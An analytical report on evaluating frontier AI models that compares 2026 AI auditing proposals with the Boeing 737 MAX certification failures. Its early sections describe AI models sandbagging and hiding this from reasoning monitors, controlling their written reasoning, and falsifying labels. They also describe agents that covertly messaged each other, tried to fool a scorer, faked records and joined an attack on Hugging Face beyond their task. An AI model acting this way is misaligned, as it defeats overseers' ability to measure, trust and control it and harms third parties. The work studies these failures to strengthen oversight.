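METR had anticipated this difficulty in June. It found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it showed that OpenAI could detect such behaviour. But METR said it might worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra's cleaner record could mean that it misbehaves less or that it hides its misbehaviour better.

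Testers can make this less likely by using tasks that look like ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use and had both models redo the last part of each, with another AI model simulating the tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of tasks, and Sol's in 2.8 per cent. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol.

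That is better evidence than Apollo's, but the simulation was not perfect. OpenAI asked another model to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones, and it was wrong 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. OpenAI could also count only the cases in which a model wrote down its suspicion.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI tested whether it could detect this by telling Astra and Sol to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. Both models' scores fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. OpenAI then told them to hide what they were doing from a monitor, an AI model that read their reasoning for signs of sandbagging. The monitor caught Sol nearly every time but caught Astra less than 11 per cent of the time. On a set of 50 programming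 tasks, it never caught Astra.

Astra underperformed because OpenAI told it to, so the experiment does not show that the model would do so of its own accord. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model if it tried.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) looked for a remedy by setting two teams against each other. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and the other tried to work out which ones. Better prompts did not reliably bring out the hidden ability, but further training consistently did, even with only one correct example of the task.

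Examiners could use this method today if developers let them train the model. They would also need a correct example, which may not exist for a task that no expert has completed. An honest model may improve with training too, so a higher score does not prove that the model was holding back. A model that had learned on its own to underperform might not respond as these five did. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training for now but say it needs more research.

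### How many clean runs are enough?

One success shows that a model can do something, as AISI's cyber tests illustrated, but no number of failures shows that it cannot. At best, failures put a limit on how often it happens. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing nothing in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to about 5 per cent when *np* is 3. After *n* clean runs, the upper end of the 95 per cent range for *p* is therefore

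**3 ÷ n**

If a system completes ten test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent at the same confidence level takes about 300 runs without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

In OpenAI's 54,218 simulated coding tasks, neither model was flagged for the most severe category, misbehaviour as part of a wider plan. By the formula, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 18,000. At that rate, a million such tasks a day would produce about 55 cases daily.

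The formula also holds only if the monitor catches every case. If it catches only one in ten, 300 clean runs rule out only rates above 10 per cent, rather than rates above 1 per cent.

Repeated runs of the same task may not be independent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. A tester would learn little more from running a task in either group 300 times than from running it once.

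Even many clean runs cover only the conditions tested. Apollo also ran its labelling task 20,000 times with instructions that explained the harm false labels would cause, and Astra falsified none. The formula puts the rate below 0.015 per cent. Without the explanation, Astra falsified labels in 0.17 per cent of runs, more than ten times that limit. Both results can be correct, but an official who saw only the first would have badly underestimated how often Astra falsified labels without the explanation.

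### The agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the scoring while taking ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag test in which an agent has to use a particular software flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how this led to the attack on Hugging Face.

ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks tended to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

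Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without hacking anything. They could have submitted those flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. Although OpenAI had not set up any such check, the agents spent days trying to fool it. They tried to replace their targets with easier ones, interfere with the marking and falsify the records of their own actions.

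On 11 July about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Their reasoning shows they recognised that this was outside their task. Many of them stopped running early the next day, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

An agent could have got full marks on this test without being able to exploit the flaw it was supposed to use, or a low score despite having the skill that the agents showed in breaking into a real company. About 7 per cent of the records METR examined also contained faked entries, although all the ones it found were small experiments. These agents were trying to produce false results, whereas the Navy's depth recorder had produced them by accident.

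OpenAI had switched off its hacking filters for the test, and it believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, the risk from ordinary customers is lower, but the test is no safer, because examiners need the filters off.

METR's investigation also relied on an unreliable AI. Three investigators, one from the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long. They had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, although about 5 per cent of the attacking agents were themselves Sol. It made mistakes and often accepted the attackers' justifications uncritically, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. The investigators could trace the messages to the agents that sent them, so the broad sequence of events is fairly secure. Their account of the agents' motives depends more on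 what Sol chose to show the investigators.

### Can examiners look inside the model instead?

METR could investigate the agents' motives only because the agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked. An examiner has good evidence of a deliberate choice if a model writes that it intends to cheat and then cheats, but learns much less if the model writes nothing suspicious.

OpenAI reported in September that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Astra writes out less of its reasoning than Sol, sometimes none, and more often leaves out information a monitor would need. It can also control what it writes. OpenAI tested this by giving models rules for their reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters or avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 1.7 per cent.

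Astra also relies less on written reasoning. AISI tested both models on mathematics problems without any written reasoning. Sol succeeded half the time on problems that would take a person 3.6 minutes, and Astra did so on problems that would take 30.9 minutes. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

OpenAI found most of the evasion when it had told Astra to evade monitoring. In one test, however, Astra wrote less after merely learning that a monitor would read its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught all of Astra's attacks on a decoy computer system.

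An attack on a computer system is easy to notice, but a wrong answer looks the same whether the model made a mistake or chose it deliberately. OpenAI's regular monitor had access to both reasoning and actions in the multiple-choice experiment, yet it detected almost none of the sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) therefore calls for ways of auditing models that do not depend on their written reasoning.

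The obvious way to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, is *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. One common tool is a probe, a small program that researchers train to recognise a pattern in the model's internal calculations. Researchers can train a probe to recognise refusals because they can easily collect and label examples. They have no comparable collection of cases in which a model sandbagged without being told or trained to, so they cannot be sure that a probe for sandbagging would work on a real case.

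The researchers in Taylor's experiment could examine the five models' internals, but they still recommended further training as the short-term remedy. Interpretability may help an examiner tell whether a model failed a question or refused it, but it does not remove the need to test the model.

### What imperfect tests can still support

As AISI's comparisons showed, an imperfect test can still rank models if its faults affect them all about equally. METR's January revision gives some support for this. Most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time for horizons changed from 165 days to 131. A government could have concluded from either figure that models were improving very quickly. AISI's spring warning about Mythos Preview was also sound.

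A rough estimate can be good enough when every value in its range leads to the same decision. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, ran from 75 to 350 minutes. Even 350 minutes was only a modest advance on earlier models, and METR judged the model low-risk. For Sol, the range was 5 to 40 hours under one marking rule and 13 to 11,400 hours under another. A government could not have made one decision that suited every value in those ranges.

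Comparing Sol with other models did not solve the problem either, because Sol cheated more than the others, so the marking rule affected its results more. Even so, METR's judgement that Sol could not automate AI research looks right so far. In September, OpenAI placed Astra, a more capable model, below even the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, though OpenAI was assessing its own product.

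## Checks done by others: the Boeing 737 MAX and auditors of AI companies

A government that cannot judge an AI system itself can have someone else do it. The EU's AI Office may appoint outside experts to test a model, and in 2026 American legislators and AI companies proposed several kinds of independent checkers. Aviation regulators have relied on others for much longer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees approve parts of their aircraft on its behalf. The practice had an excellent safety record until two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

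### Boeing employees with FAA authority

Before a new airliner can carry passengers, the FAA must certify that its design meets the safety rules. American law lets the agency delegate parts of this work to qualified private individuals. At Boeing, it authorised certain employees to check systems and designs. Boeing still paid them, but they acted for the FAA when they found that a system complied with the rules. A dedicated FAA office supervised them and kept some decisions for itself.

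After the crashes, the FAA asked an international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine the certification of the MAX's flight controls. The team had an independent chairman and 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The FAA members had not worked on certifying the aircraft. The team reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing.

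The FAA certified the first MAX in March 2017. Because the aircraft was a variation on a 1967 design, the rule required officials to reassess only the parts Boeing had changed and whatever those changes affected. They compared the MAX with earlier 737s one change at a time. The team concluded that officials had followed the rule correctly, but that it did not require them to examine how all the changes worked together.

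Boeing was also rushing to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes great pressure to cut costs and keep the programme on schedule.

### How MCAS grew

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them in a different position. As a result, the nose tended to rise too readily in some conditions. Boeing dealt with this by adding software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

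Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, and let it move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. It later extended the system to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. An engineer would expect an increase of about this size. The extra force from moving the stabiliser is roughly proportional to

**v² × θ**

where *v* is the aircraft's speed through the air and *θ* is the angle of the movement. At half the speed, the stabiliser has to move four times as far to have the same effect, and 2.5 degrees is about four times 0.6.

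However, the larger limit made a false activation much more dangerous. MCAS took its reading from one of two sensors that measured the angle at which the air met the aircraft. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight. It could do so again after the pilots had corrected the movement, and two uncorrected activations would move the stabiliser by 5 degrees.

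Boeing relied on pilots to stop MCAS if it activated falsely, although most of them did not know it existed. Federal guidelines assumed that they would respond within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". The stabiliser moved at about 0.27 degrees a second, so it would have moved about 1 degree in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees within ten.

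### What the FAA did not know

According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, when MCAS changed, Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessments or identify how much extra work the new version might create for pilots. None of the certification documents Boeing submitted evaluated MCAS as a complete system, and the information was spread over so many of them that it was hard to tell whether the system complied with the rules.

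FAA engineers were poorly placed to notice because some had limited experience of important technical features of the MAX, and the agency had too few specialists on the project. The team found that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and could not independently assess the certification work Boeing proposed for it. The board that decided what training pilots needed was not fully aware of the system either, because a draft of the pilots' manual no longer mentioned it.

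The review treats much of this as poor communication. The House committee calls it a "culture of concealment" and has some strong evidence. A June 2013 internal email described a meeting about presenting MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. A Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed to the plan. Boeing also kept the test pilot's ten-second result to itself, as the rules allowed.

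The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report in harsher language than the international team used, but the two accounts are compatible. Boeing deliberately withheld some facts, and the FAA did not ask the questions that would have revealed others.

Hiring more FAA specialists would not have solved everything. The committee heard of cases in which the FAA's own experts found a Boeing design potentially unsafe and their managers overruled them at Boeing's request. In a draft internal survey, 49 per cent of respondents believed that the agency would not address safety concerns. People who expect to be ignored are less likely to raise a concern, though the survey does not show that they were right about particular aircraft.

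### The crashes and the reforms

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX with a faulty sensor flew from Denpasar to Jakarta. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. After landing, the captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that he had cut the power.

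The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft without knowing how their colleagues had regained control. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA issued an emergency order on pilot procedures but let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019 another false reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which killed 157 people. China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

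The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once per event. The FAA appointed independent specialists in safety, aircraft systems and flight testing to evaluate the new version (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022).

In December 2020 Congress changed the law but kept delegation. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can take over a safety-critical control without a command from the pilots. The FAA must approve each person a manufacturer chooses for delegated work, and managers who improperly pressure these people risk a fine.

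### Why Congress kept delegation

If the FAA did all the work itself, it would need specialists in almost everything Boeing builds and would have to pay enough to keep them. Most aviation authorities delegate for this reason, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The review concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays properly involved.

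The safety record supports this. In the five years before the review, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and US airlines had lost only one passenger in more than ten years. Flying can therefore remain very safe while a regulator delegates a great deal. How much delegation contributed is unclear from these figures, because good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also helped.

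The House committee thought the FAA had delegated too much, as did 43 per cent of respondents to the FAA's staff survey. The dispute is about how much to delegate and how closely to supervise, and both reports called for a stronger FAA.

The MAX suggests four questions to ask about any check that a government leaves to others:

1. **Who appoints and pays the checker?** Boeing's delegates depended on Boeing for their careers, and the international team heard of signs of undue pressure on them.
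2. **What may the checker see?** The training board could not judge a system that was missing from the manual.
3. **Whom must the checker tell?** In 2016 one of Boeing's delegates raised concerns inside the company about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings, which were the main causes of both crashes. He did not pass them on to the FAA.
4. **Can the government repeat the work?** The FAA had the power to do so but not enough experienced engineers. The international team later spent two weeks going through Boeing's certification records and found many of the gaps.

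The US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo would have done badly on the first and last of these, because the station that designed it also tested it and nobody else repeated the tests.

### Five arrangements from 2026

AI has nothing as well established as aircraft certification. The FAA delegated to Boeing's employees a power that it already had and could take back. No American agency certifies AI models, so none has a similar power to delegate. In 2026 companies and legislators came up with substitutes.

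On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits", one of them external. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Earlier that month Anthropic had promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI had said it would do the same.

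California passed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" that assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Under a draft bill in Congress, CAISI, the US testing office, would license and oversee similar verification organisations.

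| | Who appoints and pays the checker? | What may it see? | Who must hear its findings? | Can the government repeat the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Boeing's delegates** | Boeing, with FAA authorisation | Boeing's designs and tests | The FAA, for formal approvals | Yes, but the FAA had too few specialists |
| **White House accord** | The company appoints; payment is left open | Left to the company and the auditor | A committee of the company's board | No provision |
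| **Embedded evaluators** | The company | Whatever the company allows | No legal duty | No provision |
| **California's SB 813** | The company may hire and pay a state-designated organisation | Left to their contract | The state receives a yearly report on methods, not on findings | No provision |
| **Draft federal bill** | The company must have an auditor licensed by CAISI | – | The company, which need not follow the advice | – |

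### The accord's four layers

The accord, most of which appears in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, describes the layers in order. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator independently assesses whether it does. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

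Four layers sound like a great deal of protection. If each layer misses a dangerous fault with some probability *m*, and their mistakes are independent, then

**chance that all four miss it = m₁ × m₂ × m₃ × m₄**

If each layer missed one fault in five, independently of the others, all four would miss only one in 625. Two sensors protect an aircraft better than one for the same reason, as long as they do not share a fault. But in the accord, only the first layer has to examine the model itself. The second and third examine the company's controls, and the fourth reads reports. If the company's test for hacking ability is badly designed, the internal team may confirm that staff ran it properly, the auditor may agree, and both may reassure the board. The chance of a miss would then stay close to one in five.

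An external auditor could avoid this by designing its own tests of the model. The accord allows such tests, but requires the auditor to check only whether the controls are "operating as intended". The MAX shows the risk of relying on such a standard. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that its certification had complied with the regulations, and the international team noted that rules cannot cover everything that might go wrong in a complex system. But a careful check against Boeing's own requirements might have helped, because one was that MCAS should not interfere with recovery from a dive.

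The companies also set their own standard. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. The six companies have agreed to meet regularly to work out best practices. They know more about the subject than anyone else, but they would have to pay for any test they made compulsory.

The accord improves on the California law and the draft bill in one way, because it requires the board committee to ensure that the company fixes what the auditors find. A board can also make a chief executive listen, which Boeing's delegate could not do in 2016.

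The arrangement resembles financial auditing. A company normally pays its auditors, who report to a committee of its board, and investors find the results useful. But since 2002 American law has required outside inspection of listed companies' auditors, who can lose the right to do the work. Nobody inspects the accord's auditors. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Associated Press reported that by November the administration had not said how it would monitor the commitments.

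### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator could see much more than an auditor who arrives when a model is finished. It could watch training, read internal test results as they came in and ask the engineers about them. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how useful such access is, because its account depended on six days at OpenAI with records that outsiders could not otherwise read.

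Evaluators also need to see how an AI agent reached its result. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Someone who checks only the booking may conclude that the agent succeeded, even if it made a huge mistake on the way. To find the mistake, an evaluator would have to read the full record of the agent's steps.

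But AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or do without their evaluations altogether, as the Associated Press points out. An evaluator that needs a company to keep inviting it back has a reason to be tactful about what it finds. Boeing's delegates were in a similar position, although they had formal authority from the FAA.

A company could reduce this problem by promising access for a fixed period and agreeing in advance that the evaluator may take serious concerns directly to the government. If the company then ended the arrangement early, officials would at least know that something had happened.

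### California's voluntary auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September. Its most careful provisions, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), concern the auditor's independence. A company may pay a verification organisation at reasonable market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The organisation must not depend on the company for its management or operations. The state can develop grounds for suspending an organisation that misrepresents its work, has a damaging conflict of interest or fails to protect its computers.

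These rules would prevent the crudest kind of corruption, but an auditor whose fee is guaranteed this year may still worry that a severe report will lead the company to hire a more lenient competitor next year. This pressure would be weaker if the state chose the auditor itself or required the company to keep the same one for several years.

The law does not require companies to hire a verification organisation. It gives the organisation no right of access to a model, so the organisation sees only what the company agrees to show it. Each year the organisation must send the state and the legislature a summary of its standards and methods, along with changes to its funding and governance, but it does not have to include the results of its audits. It may remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from the report if it explains why and keeps the full version for five years.

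A report on methods is still useful, because a specialist could use it to compare different auditors' methods and could spot a weak test from a good description, without knowing how any model had scored. But the state would not learn from it that a particular model had failed.

Earlier versions of the bill gave companies more reason to take part. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the first drafts would have let approved private bodies certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. This protection would also have encouraged developers to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it.

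The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, but the state has until 2028 to write the criteria for auditors. An organisation cannot file its first yearly report until at least 12 months after its designation, so legislators may not receive any reports until 2029, and models could change a great deal by then.

### Licensed auditors under CAISI

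The draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, comes closer to the FAA's system because a government office would supervise the checkers. Transformer reports that leading AI companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. As of July, the bill's sponsors had not introduced it. Most Democrats disliked a provision in a discussion draft that would have overridden state laws, so the bill had little chance of passing in that Congress.

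A company that can ignore its auditor may still find it awkward to do so, especially if the auditor's advice becomes public after an accident. But the company feels this pressure only if somebody outside it knows what the advice was. Boeing faced no such pressure in 2016 over its delegate's concerns, which became public only after the crashes.

Under licensing, CAISI would also have to supervise auditors, and it might still have to test models itself. The FAA office at Boeing had to make some certification decisions itself and supervise the delegates who made the rest, and it lacked the staff to do both well. CAISI is short of staff too. To supervise auditors properly, some of its staff would have to understand the tests well enough to recognize when an auditor had chosen the wrong one, and the best way to keep that skill is to continue testing models. The $100 million in the draft bill would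 help if Congress provided it.

Delegation might save CAISI a lot of routine work, such as running the same test on several versions of a model. CAISI could then repeat a sample of the auditors' tests. If it secretly chose one audit in ten to repeat, and an auditor cut corners on 20 audits, the chance that at least one of those would be repeated is about 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰). To repeat an audit, CAISI would need the same version of the model, the same tools and the auditor's full records. Unless a law required companies to keep and supply these, CAISI would again depend on their cooperation.

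### Waiting for somebody to tell the government

Even an honest checker helps the government only if it reports its findings in time. In September 2026, the Australian government learned that a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, had been accessed in June. Until then, officials who depended on disclosure had no particular reason to examine the portal's records, look for similar activity elsewhere or warn anyone who might have been affected.

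An external auditor under the White House accord might not have shortened such a delay. The auditor would report to the company's board, and none of the accord's four layers requires the board to tell the government. A company may also want to finish its own investigation before it says anything, which is reasonable if the facts are unclear, but the people affected lose that time. A short deadline for a first notice would help, and the company could send the details later.

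Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, seems to have recognised the problem. Its vice-chair, Scott Kupor, told CNBC on 12 October that AI companies must test their products before release and notify the government when something goes wrong. According to MeriTalk, he added that the government would not take the companies' word that they had done so. He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards, while officials could still check compliance and enforce the rules.

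Kupor was describing an option the task force was considering. He said existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility were part of the answer, but these mostly apply after someone has suffered harm. To verify a model before release, the government would need to obtain the model and the auditor's records. The government would also need people who could tell a good audit from a bad one, and the FAA was short of such people even in an industry it had regulated for decades.
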